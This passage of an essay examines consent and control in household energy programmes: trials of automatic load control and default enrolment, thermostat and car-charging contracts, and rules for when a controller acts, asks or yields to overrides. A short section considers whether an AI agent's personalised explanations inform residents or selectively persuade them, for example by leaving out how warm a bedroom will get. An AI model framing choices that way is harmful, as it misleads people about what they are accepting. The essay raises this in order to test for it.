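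They may have been nearly indifferent. Someone with a well-insulated tank has hot water whether or not the tank heats between five and eight, so neither default harms her and she would accept either. Two of the trial's results support this. About 90% of cancellations involved thermostats, which suggests residents who noticed a loss of comfort often did act. Across all three programmes, homes with electric water tanks cut their use by about 6 percentage points more than homes without them, while homes with baseboard heaters did not make larger cuts. Much of the saving may therefore have come from devices that people didn't mind having switched off.

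The app records also suggest that people accepted the cuts. When someone in a Central home opened the app on the day of an event, the average cut was slightly larger. If many residents objected but hadn't noticed the events, more of them should have cancelled on those days, making the average cut smaller. This is not conclusive, because a person who opens the app may also turn off the lights or delay the washing, and these savings could hide some cancellations.

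These figures give a rough upper limit on objections among attentive residents. Central households opened the app on about 27% of days. If they were at least as likely to open it on event days, and cancelled only on days when they opened it, then the 4% of device reductions cancelled overall would be at most about 15% of the reductions on those days. Some residents who opened the app may still have been unaware of the event or unsure how to cancel, but widespread silent opposition looks unlikely in this trial.

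A small number of objectors can still matter. A 4% average could include a few households that were cold at every event and never found the cancel button. The trial recorded electricity use, app use and outdoor weather, but the analysis doesn't report how cold the rooms became.

Households earning $150,000 or more a year cut their use by about 10 percentage points less than those earning under $50,000, after allowing for the programme and appliances. Bailey and colleagues see this as a sign that effort matters, since people on high incomes value their time more. That makes sense for Tech and Manual, but in Central only cancelling the cut takes effort. If poorer Central homes also made larger cuts, this might mean that they put up with cold rooms for a dollar while richer ones cancelled. The published estimate combines all three programmes, so it can't show whether this happened.

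Automation can also fail when residents notice it and undo it. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon and colleagues, 2022), cited by Bailey and colleagues, found that people may override important settings on devices meant to reduce or shift demand, and so lose some of the expected benefits.

### Data that would separate acceptance from inattention

Utilities could test the two explanations with small changes to events that they already run. The explanations predict different results:

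| Change or measurement | If people accept the cuts | If people aren't paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| At a random sample of events, the app asks for a yes or no | Most say yes | Many say no |
| The utility reduces the steps needed to cancel | Cancellations barely change | Cancellations rise sharply |
| The utility compares residents who opened the notice with those who didn't | Both groups rarely cancel | Those who opened it cancel much more often |
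| The utility asks residents that evening whether they would have cancelled | Few would have | Many would have, but didn't notice or didn't know how |

The yes-or-no question is the most direct test because neither answer is the default. It would work best if asked only at randomly chosen events, so that residents don't get tired of it. The utility still shouldn't assume that people who never answer agree with those who do. Changing the number of steps avoids this problem because it affects everyone and needs no survey.

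The timing and wording of a survey also matter. In June 2023, the last month of the trial, Bailey and colleagues asked participants how often events were worth their time, but only "for the events you noticed", so people who were cold without knowing why could not report it. It would be better to ask on the evening of an event whether anyone at home had been uncomfortable between five and eight, without mentioning the event. If the utility asked homes that had no event that day the same question, it could also tell how much of the discomfort came from the weather.

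Any of these tests would be more useful if the utility recorded the room temperature and whether anyone was at home. It could then leave out empty houses and question the families who stayed in cold rooms without cancelling.

A lockout can still produce evidence if the thermostat records residents' attempts to change the temperature. In Colorado, such records would have shown in how many of the 22,000 homes someone tried to lower the temperature, how often they tried and how hot the room was at the time.

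## Consent: who gives it, to what, and how it is withdrawn

Some of the people whose air conditioning Xcel controlled in 2022 didn't know that it could, although the company says all its participants had volunteered. They may have signed up without realising what they had agreed to. Choose Energy, a commercial site that compares electricity plans, says many customers in Texas likewise learned about thermostat programmes only when their homes warmed up during a heatwave. The companies insist that these customers had opted in, either when they signed up for electricity or while setting up the thermostat.

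A resident can agree to three separate things. She can join a programme, and she can accept a range of actions, such as a thermostat change of up to 2 °C for up to three hours. She can also agree, often without noticing, that the company may later change the software or use her devices for a new purpose. Each of these is broader than permission for one action on one evening.

Medical ethics and data-protection law set similar conditions for consent. The person has to understand what she is agreeing to, be free to refuse, agree to something specific, and be able to withdraw easily. A signature can meet these conditions for joining a programme without meeting them for anything else the programme does. Someone who happily joins for $25 a year hasn't agreed to any particular loss of comfort if the contract sets no limit on it.

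### Two programme contracts

EnergyHub, an American company that controls household devices for utilities, wrote terms in January 2023 for a thermostat programme at the Maryland utility SMECO. In Britain, OVO Energy's *Charge Anytime add-on terms and conditions*, last updated in October 2024, cover a service that controls when cars charge.

| | Thermostat contract | Car-charging contract |
|---|---|---|
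| Joining | Adult with an active electricity account applies through an app or website | Customer signs up through an app or online account and pays 7p per kWh for charging the company controls |
| Permitted actions | Company may change the set-point, mode or other settings all year, with no stated limit on size, length or number | Company chooses when to charge, but must deliver the energy the driver wants by the time she sets |
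| Cancelling one action | Resident adjusts the thermostat | Driver selects "boost" and pays her ordinary rate |
| Later changes | Company may change the terms at any time and emails customers about material changes; staying in counts as acceptance | Company may change the terms or the service at any time, with reasonable notice if a change disadvantages customers |
| Leaving | Resident sends an email | Driver cancels in the app or online account |

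The car-charging contract is much more specific about what the driver could lose. If she asks for a full car by seven and the service works, the worst that can happen is that charging finishes at seven. A resident with the thermostat contract cannot work out how hot her bedroom might get. The company can also run some kinds of event while the thermostat is in "hold" mode, which people use to keep the temperature fixed, and so override a clear instruction the resident has already given.

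Companies can write tighter limits into their terms. EnergyHub's terms for a Southern California Edison programme allow a set-point change of up to 4 degrees. Participants in BC Hydro's *CaSA wifi connected peak time conservation trial*, which covered two Canadian winters from December 2018, received $25 a winter and could expect up to 15 events each winter, lasting one to three hours each, or at most 45 hours in total. The temperature change, "a few degrees", was vague, but participants had a reasonable idea of what they were agreeing to. At the other extreme, SDG&E, a Californian utility, asks customers to let it adjust their thermostats "at its sole discretion".

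Under EnergyHub's terms, customers can cancel an event simply by turning the dial. SDG&E's customers can also cancel at the thermostat or leave the programme, but they agree to receive no further rebates if they do. The wording is unclear about whether cancelling a single event ends the rebates. A customer who isn't sure will probably put up with the heat, as Rosana Hernandez did in Wisconsin when a warning mentioned her rewards.

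OVO Energy's customers can leave whenever they like and keep the credit they have earned. But some drivers connect through the car instead of a charger, and if they delete the app without first deleting their account in it, OVO can still control their charging. Most people would assume that deleting the app had ended the arrangement. Octopus Energy has a better design for hot water in New Zealand. Customers choose their level of control and leave by setting it to "off".

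Equipment charges can make it expensive to leave a programme that has no exit fee. Octopus Energy's British terms for renting a Nest thermostat include a £25 fee for cancelling within three years, plus an 18-month minimum charge for anyone who cancels in the first 18 months.

Both contracts are weakest on later changes. EnergyHub can re-enrol customers automatically each year under whatever terms then apply, and it treats silence after an email as agreement. It promises notice of material changes to the terms, but a software update can make a home less comfortable without changing the terms. If the new version gives comfort less weight, the company can use the same permission more aggressively. OVO's promise of notice also covers changes to the service, but only those that disadvantage customers, and in practice OVO will usually decide which ones do.

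A limit on the result, such as a driver's deadline for charging a car, protects residents better than a promise of notice because it still applies after the software changes. OVO can enter a car into several grid markets, and its list is open-ended, but the driver's deadline applies in all of them. A driver might still object to a purpose. For example, someone who joined to prevent blackouts might not want to help data centres run through the peak. A reasonable rule would require companies to get new consent whenever they add a purpose or widen a limit, but only to give notice of smaller changes.

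Contracts also bundle separate permissions. To get SDG&E's rebate, a customer must let the utility share her energy and billing data with the thermostat's manufacturer so that the manufacturer can improve its products, which has nothing to do with lowering peak demand. OVO bars drivers from entering their car, their household or any other low-carbon device they own into another company's flexibility scheme. For the car, this prevents two companies from claiming the same response, but a driver who also has a heat pump cannot sell its flexibility elsewhere.

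### Enrolling people by default

A utility can also enrol everyone who doesn't object. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020; final version in *The Review of Economic Studies*, 2021) analysed a large randomised trial of this approach in Sacramento, California.

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) tested two price plans in the summers of 2012 and 2013. Customers on the ordinary plan paid 9.4 cents per kWh for the first 700 kWh each month and 17.7 cents after that. The time-of-use plan charged 27 cents from 4 to 7 p.m. every working day. The critical-peak plan charged 75 cents in those hours on 12 event days each summer, with at least a day's notice. Both were slightly cheaper than the ordinary plan at all other times. A household that kept using 2.5 kW through a critical-peak event would pay $5.63 for those three hours, compared with about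 70 cents at the ordinary plan's lower rate.

SMUD randomly chose which households to invite and which to enrol by default, and left a control group of about 46,000 on the ordinary plan. To recruit the invited households, it sent two mailings, hung cards on their front doors and made phone calls for two months. The households it enrolled by default got one mailing and a reminder postcard, and could opt out by phone, text or email.

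| | Critical-peak, invited | Critical-peak, by default | Time-of-use, invited | Time-of-use, by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 9,190 | 846 | 12,735 | 2,407 |
| On the plan at the start | 20.1% | 96.0% | 19.3% | 97.9% |
| On the plan after two summers, leaving out those who moved | 18.9% | 89.4% | 18.1% | 92.6% |
| Average cut on event days across the whole group, per peak hour | 0.129 kWh | 0.305 kWh | 0.091 kWh | 0.130 kWh |

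When SMUD enrolled households by default, it expected about half to stay. Nearly all stayed, although only a fifth would have joined if invited. So about four in five of the people enrolled by default on the critical-peak plan were there because they had done nothing.

Fowlie and colleagues call these people passive consumers and estimate how they behaved by comparing the groups. The default group contains the willing joiners and the passive consumers, whereas in the invited group only the willing joiners are on the plan. The difference between the two groups therefore comes from the passive consumers, who make up about 76% of households (96% minus 20%):

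cut per passive household = (0.305 − 0.129) ÷ 0.76 = about 0.23 kWh per peak hour

By the paper's fuller calculation, passive consumers responded to the price by cutting 0.242 kWh, about a tenth of average use in those hours. This estimate assumes that people willing to join respond equally whether they sign up or the utility enrols them. Those who signed up cut much more, 0.658 kWh, or about a quarter of average use. Under time-of-use prices, passive consumers cut only 0.05 to 0.06 kWh.

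The gap narrowed between the first and second summers. Passive consumers' cut in electricity use during critical peaks grew from 0.186 to 0.310 kWh, while the willing joiners' cut shrank from 0.714 to 0.588 kWh. Some passive consumers may have learned from their bills, since customers whose first-year bill was at least 20% higher than before the trial made significantly larger cuts in the second year.

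### The case for and against default enrolment

Across everyone offered the critical-peak plan, the group enrolled by default cut its electricity use more than twice as much as the group invited to join. Fowlie and colleagues estimate that, over ten years and across all of SMUD's residential customers, the plan would bring the utility a net benefit of $55.4 million with default enrollment and $8.4 million with invitations. The time-of-use plan would gain $23 million with default enrollment and lose $0.5 million with invitations.

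The flat price is also a default, and few customers ever chose it. Keeping everyone on it until they ask to leave favours people who use a lot of electricity at the peak, at the expense of those who don't. About half of the households in the trial would have paid less on the critical-peak plan without changing how they used electricity.

If they had not changed their use, 96% of households would have seen their monthly bills move by less than $10 on the critical-peak plan. Fowlie and colleagues calculate that working out which plan was cheaper would have been worth about $3 to $31 per household over two years, depending on the assumptions, so ignoring the letter may have been sensible. In a survey after the trial, almost 90% of participants said they were satisfied with their plan, compared with 80% of the control group.

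The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. SMUD sent it only to participants still on the plans, and 26% of those enrolled by default replied, so it missed the people who had left and most of those who never opened their mail. Fowlie and colleagues point out that customers may have trusted SMUD to choose well for them. More people might leave plans run by a less trusted company.

A more serious objection is that households that stood to lose money were about as likely to stay as those that stood to gain. Of the households that opted out of the critical-peak plan, 48% would have paid less by staying. An opt-out protects people only if they use it, and in Sacramento most of those who would be harmed didn't. Reminders help somewhat. More people left after SMUD wrote to them before the second summer, which suggests that some had stayed until then without agreeing to the plan.

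Sometimes more than a fifth of invited households opt in. Fowlie and colleagues mention a small experiment in Los Alamos in which 64% opted in to time-varying prices. Participants were guaranteed not to lose money and could gain some. They had also already volunteered for an experiment, so the guarantee was probably not the only reason so many opted in.

The SMUD trial tested prices, so its results don't transfer directly to load control. Households placed on a new price still decided whether to run the air conditioning, and those that ignored the change lost a few dollars. A household that ignores load control can end up with a hot bedroom. Default enrolment seems acceptable for a price plan if the utility refunds first-year losses and sends reminders. It may also be acceptable for a hot-water tank or car charger if the company guarantees hot water or a charged car. The company should get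 a household's explicit consent before controlling its heating or cooling.

### High bills and free choice

Tammy Nemeth, an energy analyst, argues in an opinion piece that virtual power plants are not really voluntary, because many families with high electricity bills feel compelled to sign up. The usual reply is that companies pay participants, who can leave when they like. Under Octopus Energy's *Intelligent Octopus Terms and Conditions* in New Zealand, for example, customers get a $10 credit for each complete month and can stop at any time, but while they take part they must do all their home car charging through the service.

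Nemeth gives no figures for how many families feel compelled, and the trials suggest that most people can refuse. Four in five Sacramento households did not accept SMUD's invitation, despite the phone calls. In Bailey and colleagues' Canadian trial, 58% declined the programme with automatic control, although all of them were homeowners and few were likely to have badly needed the money.

Her argument is stronger when the discount is large. Octopus EV calculates that driving 12,000 miles takes 3,243 kWh. At that mileage, a driver who normally pays 25p per kWh saves about £580 a year on OVO's 7p rate. The driver is free to leave but would lose that saving without another cheap rate, so staying may not feel like a choice to a family that is behind on its bills.

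Whether this matters depends on what the family gives up in return. A family whose car charges at four in the morning instead of seven in the evening gives up almost nothing, so it benefits from the discount. A similar discount for control over the heating would be more worrying, because poor households might accept cold rooms for the money and then not cancel events if cancelling cost them any of it. A hard minimum temperature would solve most of this problem, and so would offering help with bills whether or not a household joins. Utilities could also check whether customers in arrears join more often and cancel less often than others.

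Nemeth also predicts that voluntary programmes will become defaults and mandates. Evidence from Sacramento partly supports this. In 2018 and 2019, some years after the trial, SMUD moved its residential customers to time-of-use prices, charging 28 cents from 5 to 8 p.m. on summer weekdays. Novan, in *Do Time-of-Use Prices Deliver Energy Savings at the Right Time?*, compares owners of Ecobee thermostats there with owners elsewhere in California. The change cut air conditioning in peak hours by 3.5 minutes an hour, or 15%, and raised set-points by 1.1 °F (0.6 °C) relative to the other areas. But this was a price change, and residents could still cool their homes as much as they were willing to pay for.

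### Who in the home agrees

Neither contract requires the customer to say whether anyone else lives in the home. EnergyHub requires the customer to be an adult with an electricity account and a connected thermostat. That person agrees to the temperature on behalf of any partner, children, lodgers or grandparents who live there. The thermostat that Tony Talarico found locked in Colorado was in his partner's home.

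The people in a home also change. About a quarter of the households in the Sacramento trial moved within 16 months. SMUD dropped them from the trial and did not enrol the people who moved in. A programme that tied consent to the thermostat instead of the person would soon control many homes whose occupants had never agreed to it. Companies should ask for consent again when the name on the account changes. They should also ask existing customers again occasionally, since a person who joined ten years ago may now have a baby or a heart condition.

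**Tenants.** 

BC Hydro accepted only the named account owner into its thermostat trial and excluded homes where tenants shared the owner's meter. SMUD likewise excluded master-metered accounts, where one meter typically serves several homes. Where a landlord controls the heating, the landlord could collect the payment while the tenant sits in a cold room. These rules prevent that, but they also exclude such tenants from the payments and leave little evidence about how they would fare. Elsewhere, the tenant tends to be the one who must ask permission. Octopus EV requires a customer who isn't the account holder, such as a tenant, to get explicit permission from the account holder or homeowner before switching supplier to get its charging credit. A landlord can reasonably decide which equipment to install, but only the people who live with the temperature should be able to agree to an event.

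**Partners.** Hargreaves and colleagues observed that people at home care about controlling one another as well as their appliances. An abusive partner who holds the thermostat account can turn the heating down from another building, even after moving out, and can blame the electricity company if the home is in a load-control programme. The other partner may be unable to withdraw, because OVO requires the driver to delete an account that only its holder can open, and EnergyHub expects an email from the participant. A manual control that no app can lock would help, as would a way for any adult living there to take the home out of the programme. The company should be careful about alerting the account holder when someone uses either of these, because the alert could endanger the person who used it.

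**People whose health depends on warmth or cooling.** Citizens Advice warns the British government that some people need predictable warmth, struggle with complex digital interfaces or cannot easily change their routines, and asks it to keep reviewing how equality law applies to them. SMUD excluded households in its medical-assistance programmes from the Sacramento trial, so the fact that 96% stayed on the critical-peak plan is no evidence that default enrolment is safe for someone with a serious illness.

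Such households should still be able to join some programmes, since many of them need the money. They could enrol a water tank or a car but not the heating, or set a minimum temperature that applies during events. The company shouldn't ask for a diagnosis before it accepts that minimum. People often don't want their electricity supplier to know about an illness, and some who need the minimum, such as parents of a newborn, have no diagnosis to give.

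### Combining several people's views

A system that asks everyone must still combine their answers into one decision. Suppose three members of a household would each accept a cooler living room with a probability of 0.9, while the fourth, who has a lung disease, would accept it with a probability of 0.1. The controller lowers the temperature if the combined figure is above 0.5.

| Rule | Combined figure | Does the room get cooler? |
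|---|---|---|
| Account holder decides | 0.9 or 0.1, depending on who holds the account | Yes or no |
| Average of the four | 0.7 | Yes |
| Least willing member | 0.1 | No |
| Chance that all four accept, if they decide independently | 0.07 | No |

The four people want the same things in every row, so only the rule changes the result. Wu and colleagues' simulation uses the average, under which the fourth member's view would have to count at least three times as much as each of the others' to stop the plan. Her influence also depends on how many people she lives with. With one willing housemate the average would be 0.5, and with seven it would be 0.8, though the cold would harm her just as much.

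Following the least willing member protects that person, but it also lets them block changes that harm no one. A teenager who dislikes all automation could stop the car from charging overnight. It makes more sense to choose the rule according to what is at stake. Averaging the household's preferences is good enough for timing the dishwasher. For room temperature, each person could set a minimum for the rooms they use, and the controller could average the household's preferences without letting a room fall below the highest minimum set for it.

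A veto should also apply only to the company's adjustments, so that if one person refuses an adjustment, the heating carries on as before. If one person could veto the heating itself, a controlling partner could keep the whole house cold.

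## When a system should act, ask or stop

Residents who have agreed to automatic control can still object to a particular action, and may want to stop it after it has started. Before each action, the controller can go ahead, ask first or leave things as they are. The best choice depends on how likely the residents are to object, how much an unwanted action would harm them, and whether anyone is likely to answer if asked.

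### From advice to unattended action

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale of automation in a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Karjalainen's *Should it be automatic or manual* (2013) adapted it for homes. The table reduces that version to five levels and adds what happens when the resident does nothing.

| Level | What the system does | If the resident doesn't respond |
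|---|---|---|
| Advises | Suggests an action for the resident to carry out | Nothing changes |
| Asks | Proposes an action and waits for a yes | Nothing changes |
| Gives notice | Announces an action and allows time to veto it | The action goes ahead |
| Acts and reports | Acts, then tells the resident | The action stands |
| Acts unattended | Acts without telling the resident | The action stands, and she may not know about it |

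A system that asks permission and one that gives notice can send almost the same message. "Heating down 1 °C from five to seven tonight" could end with "Reply YES to accept" or "Reply NO to cancel". If nobody reads the message, the heating goes down only with the second ending.

In surveys, people tend to say they would rather be asked before a system acts. *Proactive Smart Home Assistants for Automation* (He and Jazizadeh) surveyed 58 students and employees on a university campus about an assistant that adjusts the thermostat to save energy. On a five-point scale, an assistant that makes suggestions and waits for a response scored 4.10, one that only obeys commands 3.76, one that acts and then asks for feedback 3.21, and a fully automatic one 2.66. Most respondents had never owned a smart-home device, so these scores mostly reflect first impressions.

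*Tariff Agent* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2015) let people choose how much authority to give software that selected their electricity tariff. Each day, the software calculated which of several tariffs would be cheapest for the household the next day. Participants could have it text a suggestion and wait for a "Yes", switch the tariff and send a text, or switch without a text. The tariffs were invented, but the electricity use was real, and participants kept whatever remained of a fixed budget. Everyone started with suggestions. In a two-week trial with 10 people, five moved to automatic switching with a text, and in a six-week trial, four of 12 did. Nobody in either trial chose switching without a text. One participant who automated the switching said she was too busy for another task, and that the confirmation text made her feel in control.

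In the longer trial, participants accepted 38% of the 139 suggestions they received by text. They had already accepted another 49 on the website before a text went out, which brought the total to just over half of all suggestions. The software's choice was the cheapest tariff 65% of the time, and the participants' actual tariff was the cheapest 61% of the time, so deciding on each change themselves did not get them better tariffs.

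Participants helped more when they told the software how much electricity they expected to use the next day, for example because guests were coming. Of these 110 entries, 85 (77%) led to the right tariff. Participants chose which days to make entries, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a controller gains more by asking residents for facts only they know than by asking them to approve its calculations.

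### Choosing a level for each device

Karjalainen showed 14 people in Finland four designs for each of three systems, from manual to fully automatic. For heating, 11 chose a thermostat they could set from 19 to 24 °C. For hours of very high electricity prices, 10 chose a system that blocks heavy appliances but lets residents override it, and the other four preferred a warning the day before. Nobody chose blocking without an override, although it was described as giving the lowest bill. Opinions were more divided on managing the home's solar panels and heat pump, where 11 people chose one of the two more manual designs and two wanted full automation.

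Only one of the 14 interviewees chose the same level for all three systems. One, who had trained in plumbing, thought residents should not be able to adjust their heating at all, because fixed temperatures save energy, but wanted to run the home's energy production by hand because they distrusted automation. Most interviewees had never used two of the three systems, so some might change their minds after using them for a winter.

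Other studies disagree about how much the device matters. *Eliciting Occupants' Preferences for Direct Load Control in Residential Buildings* finds that payment and device type most influence whether people accept remote control. *One service fits all*, a German study, finds that preferences differ little between device types, that people generally prefer automated services, and that electric-car owners have no special need for control. *Household Preferences for Home Energy Management Systems*, a 2025 Swiss survey by Firoozyalizadeh, McKenna and colleagues, finds that automation had no significant effect on people's choices on average, but that individuals differed widely. An average effect near zero can occur when one group wants automation and another avoids it, so a level of automation chosen for the average customer may suit neither group.

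People's stated concerns about automated control can also differ from their choices in practice. In *Appliance-level Flexible Scheduling for Socio-technical Smart Grid Optimisation* (2019), 57% of respondents said being cold in winter or warm in summer would make automated control uncomfortable, more than named any other drawback. But Imperial College London's *Leveraging Automation and Incentives to Enhance Power Demand Flexibility* describes a trial in over 1,000 homes in Delhi and Mumbai where households chose which appliances to put on a remote switch, and 80% chose an air conditioner. Switching appliances off at random times cut household demand by 8% on average. The air conditioner may have been the only large appliance these homes could connect, so the choice doesn't show that they cared little about being cool.

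Letting residents set a level for every device makes the system more complicated, as Karjalainen points out, and many would never do it. Eight of the 12 people in the longer tariff trial kept the level they started with. The maker therefore needs to choose a sensible default for each device. A car with a guaranteed departure time can charge automatically and report afterwards. A washing machine needs more care because Karjalainen's interviewees worried about noise at night, clothes going mouldy in the drum, and leaks while they were out, which one of them thought the insurance would not cover. The maker could ask once which hours are acceptable and then let the machine run by itself during those hours.

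Letting residents choose the system's level of autonomy can also shift blame onto them. Alan and colleagues found that participants who could adjust the level took responsibility for the software's mistakes. This may keep people using an imperfect system, but it could also lead them to blame themselves for faults that the company should fix.

### A rule for asking

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes an email assistant that decided when to act and when to ask. It read incoming messages and guessed whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on how likely that was, and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment. If it asked and got no answer, it took that as a no and withdrew.

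The same reasoning applies to a controller that is considering whether to lower the heating. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The action is worth V = 50p to the household if they want it and costs them L = 200p if they don't. It is unwanted with probability p. Asking costs c = 5p in interruption, and someone answers with probability r = 0.3. The expected values are:

act without asking = (1 − p)V − pL

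ask, with silence as yes = (1 − p)V − (1 − r)pL − c

ask, with silence as no = r(1 − p)V − c

If the system treats no reply as approval, the household gets every action it wants, but also the unwanted ones that nobody rejects in time. Treating no reply as refusal prevents every unwanted action but also blocks most of the wanted ones.

| Policy | 10% chance that the action is unwanted | 30% chance that the action is unwanted |
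|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 25p | −25p |
| Ask, with silence as yes | 26p | −12p |
| Ask, with silence as no | 8.5p | 5.5p |
| Do nothing | 0p | 0p |

How the system interprets silence can matter more than whether it asks. In the 10% column, asking and treating silence as yes is only 1p better than not asking, while treating silence as no instead of yes costs 17.5p. In the 30% column, the same switch from yes to no gains 17.5p and turns a loss into a small benefit.

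Treating silence as yes and treating it as no give equal results when the chance of an objection, p, equals V ÷ (V + L), which is 20% here. Acting without asking stops being worthwhile at the same point. The two thresholds match because the meaning of silence matters only when nobody answers, and the controller is then in the same position as one that could not ask. Silence should therefore mean yes if the action would have been worth taking unasked, and no otherwise. With these numbers, the controller should act without asking when the chance of an objection is below about 8%. It should ask and treat silence as yes from there to 20%, ask and treat silence as no from 20% to 67%, and leave the heating alone above 67%.

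One home needs different levels for different devices because L varies between them. If moving a car's charge costs an unwilling driver only 10p, because the car will be ready in the morning anyway, asking is never worth the 5p interruption. If a cold room could harm a frail resident by the equivalent of £20, the system should treat silence as a refusal once the chance of an objection passes 2.4%. V should include only what residents gain, because a company that also counted its own profit would act without asking far more often than residents would want.

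The rule also assumes that objectors are as likely to answer as everyone else. If objectors answer 60% of the time, asking and treating silence as a yes yields 6p in the 30% column instead of −12p. If they answer only 10% of the time, perhaps because they are ill or asleep, this policy yields 22p in the 10% column, which is less than acting without asking. A company can estimate how often objectors answer by calling a sample of the people who did not reply.

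### Permission before every event

The agent in *EnergyBridge* (August 2026), the study by Wu and colleagues already discussed for its controllers and its questionnaire, needs permission before every event. The researchers simulated five households of three to five people, in buildings modelled on construction standards for Tianjin and Berlin. On each of seven days, a virtual power plant asked for lower use from 6 to 7 p.m. The process ran as follows:

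1. The agent estimated how much the home could cut, using the most similar past events.
2. It took candidate plans from ordinary scheduling programs, chose one and adapted it to the household, and a separate check rejected unsafe actions.
3. Each member of the household, played by a language model, saw the schedule, its expected consequences and an explanation, and could accept, reject or set conditions.
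4. The agent revised the plan to meet any conditions, and the simulator turned the members' averaged probabilities of acceptance into a yes or a no.
5. After a yes, the plan ran. After a no, the home followed its ordinary routine.

The last step makes the permission meaningful because it leaves a household that refuses no worse off than if nobody had asked. The researchers also count any event command that reaches a home after a refusal, and utilities could apply the same check to their own programmes.

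With the agent, homes used about 1.6 kWh during the event hour, 71% less than the 5.5 kWh they used in a separate run of their ordinary routine. The daily cost fell by about 13%. A further test covered 70 events for each method and compared the promised cut with the actual one:

| Method | Households agreed | Cut was within 20% of the promise, when they agreed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyBridge agent | 71.4% | 90.0% | 64.3% |
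| Model predictive control | 27.1% | 63.2% | 17.1% |
| Rules with mixed-integer linear programming | 22.9% | 93.8% | 21.4% |

The rule-based controller's estimates of the electricity cuts it could deliver were the most accurate, but households refused more than three-quarters of its requests. A grid operator that needs households' consent would get about three times as many dependable cuts from the agent as from the rule-based controller.

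In the same study, 584 people from across China role-played residents, and each judged three plans for the same kind of event in Tianjin. Overall acceptance was 72.1% for the agent's plans and 25.7% for those from model predictive control. Acceptance of the agent's plans varied by character, from 63.0% among people playing someone with an irregular routine to 80.2% among those playing a caregiver.

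### Informing people or persuading them

When a generic explanation replaced the personal one and the plans stayed the same, simulated acceptance fell from 77.1% to 37.1%. These percentages fit 27 and 13 acceptances out of 35 events, so the test was small, but the difference is large.

A personal explanation can be more informative. "Your hot water will be ready by nine, before your bath" tells a resident how the plan affects her, while "This plan supports the grid" does not. She may refuse the generic version because she can't tell whether she will have hot water, and explaining this helps her choose well. But an agent that remembers what people have accepted can also learn which points to stress. It could tell a price-conscious resident about the saving and leave out how warm her bedroom will get. Informative and selective explanations would both raise acceptance, so the acceptance rate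 can't be used to tell them apart.

Utilities could test whether an explanation informs people or merely persuades them by including some plans that suit the household badly. An informative explanation should make people more likely to refuse these plans, while a persuasive one would raise acceptance of good and bad plans alike. Utilities could also ask people the next day whether the evening went as they had expected. The simulated residents scored each event afterwards, but they saw the explanation again while scoring, which may have influenced the score.

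Only language models took part in the test of explanations. They were instructed to consider, among other things, how specific the explanation was, which could have exaggerated the effect of specificity. The 584 people compared whole methods, so their answers don't show how much of the agent's lead came from better plans and how much from better wording.

Role-play also removes much of what makes asking difficult. The respondents read about a warm room but did not have to sleep in it, and they neither gained nor lost money. Their ages ranged from 20 to 55, with a median of 26, so no older person judged a plan for a home with an older relative. Each respondent judged one event, whereas a real household might get a request every week and tire of answering. Most importantly, everyone answered, so r in the rule above was 1. If only 30% of homes replied to a utility's request and 72% of those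 accepted, the utility would have permission from about 22% of all homes. In Bailey and colleagues' Canadian trial, where doing nothing counted as a yes, residents cancelled for only 4% of devices.

### What makes an override work

An easy override makes it safer for a system to act without asking. Suppose a resident can stop an unwanted change after a few minutes, so that it costs her 40p instead of 200p. In the 30% column, acting without asking is then worth 23p instead of −25p. This works only if she notices the change and the override does what she expects. In *Breaching the Future* (2019), people in focus groups were more willing to accept autonomous systems in the home if they could adjust or stop the systems' actions. In Karjalainen's interviews, people who touched their thermostats only a few times a year still wanted to have them.

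An override should apply to every programme that controls a device, but only to that device, so that someone with a hot bedroom doesn't have to cancel the car's charging too. If a resident cancels only one programme, another may carry on. For *Fragmented, Not Broken*, Lee-Babineaux and Korb interviewed 19 American homeowners in late 2025, each enrolled in at least two energy programmes, all of which allowed overrides. The participants were often unsure whether the utility, the manufacturer or they themselves had changed a setting. In one home, one programme pre-cooled the rooms while another drained the battery, leaving the house uncomfortable and the battery depleted when electricity was expensive. Visitors and children also need to be able to use the override, so there should be a dial or button in the room as well as an app.

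When such conflicts made participation more trouble than it was worth, households usually dropped the most bothersome programme and kept the others. The study was a partnership with Uplight, which works with utilities on these programmes. It included only people still enrolled in several programmes, so it probably understates how many give up altogether.

Delays can cause problems both before and after a resident overrides the system. One participant in the tariff trial sometimes saw the text after the 9 p.m. deadline for changing the tariff, so she put off her laundry to suit the tariff the software had chosen. The deadline for refusing should be as late as the equipment allows, which for a water tank is the moment it would switch off. After an override, an air conditioner can restart within minutes, but a house that has warmed by 2 °C takes much longer to cool down. The thermostat should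 confirm the override at once, or the resident may think it has failed and keep pressing the button.

The override also has to last for a sensible time. If it expires after half an hour, a parent may have to get up repeatedly to keep a child's room cool. If it lasts until someone reverses it, a household could accidentally drop out for the year after one bad evening. A good default is for a single press to end the current event for that household, with a separate option to pause the programme for a week, for example during an illness.

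It is fair for a household to lose the payment for an event it cancels, which would be roughly $4 of Xcel's $25 annual credit. If cancelling instead puts the whole $25 at risk, a customer has a reason to stay in an event that does her $20 worth of harm.

A lost internet connection can leave a home stuck on a temporary setting. Suppose a utility raises a thermostat's set-point at 4 p.m. and plans to restore it with a second command at 7 p.m. If the connection fails at 5 p.m., the second command never arrives, and the house stays hot all night. The first command should include the end time so the thermostat can restore the setting by itself. The thermostat should also store the household's hard limits and accept an override without contacting a server. A car charger that loses its connection can charge at once or follow its last schedule, as long as the car is ready on time.

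A controller should also stop on its own when it can no longer assess the effect of its actions. For example, if the bedroom sensor stops reporting during an event, the controller cannot determine whether the room has passed its limit, so the safe response is to restore the residents' own setting.

### Residents' part in the design

Residents' comments shaped the second version of the tariff software. After the first trial, Alan and colleagues interviewed all 10 participants. Some said they would want fewer text reports over a longer period, so the new version let people choose a report every one, three, five or seven days. Many had forgotten what the colours on the history page meant, so the researchers added a key and short explanations of how the software estimated costs.

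All 12 people in the second trial kept the daily reports, which were the default, and described them as useful. Different people had asked for the option, so this doesn't make it a mistake. But it shows the risk of designing from interviews alone, since people can misjudge what they will want after six weeks.

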